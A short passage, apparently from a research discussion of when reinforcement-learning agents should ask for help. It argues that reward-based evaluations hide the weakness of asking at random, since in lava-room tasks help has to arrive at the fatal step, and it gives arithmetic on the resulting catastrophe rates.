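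Both studies measure reward, and random asking would probably look much worse if they counted steps into lava instead. One piece of early advice can improve the rest of an episode in the coin task, but help in a lava room has to come at the fatal step. If an agent would step into lava in 5% of rooms and asks at random on 10% of its steps, the catastrophe rate falls only to about 4.5%. The agent would have to ask on 90% of its steps to bring the rate down to 0.5%.
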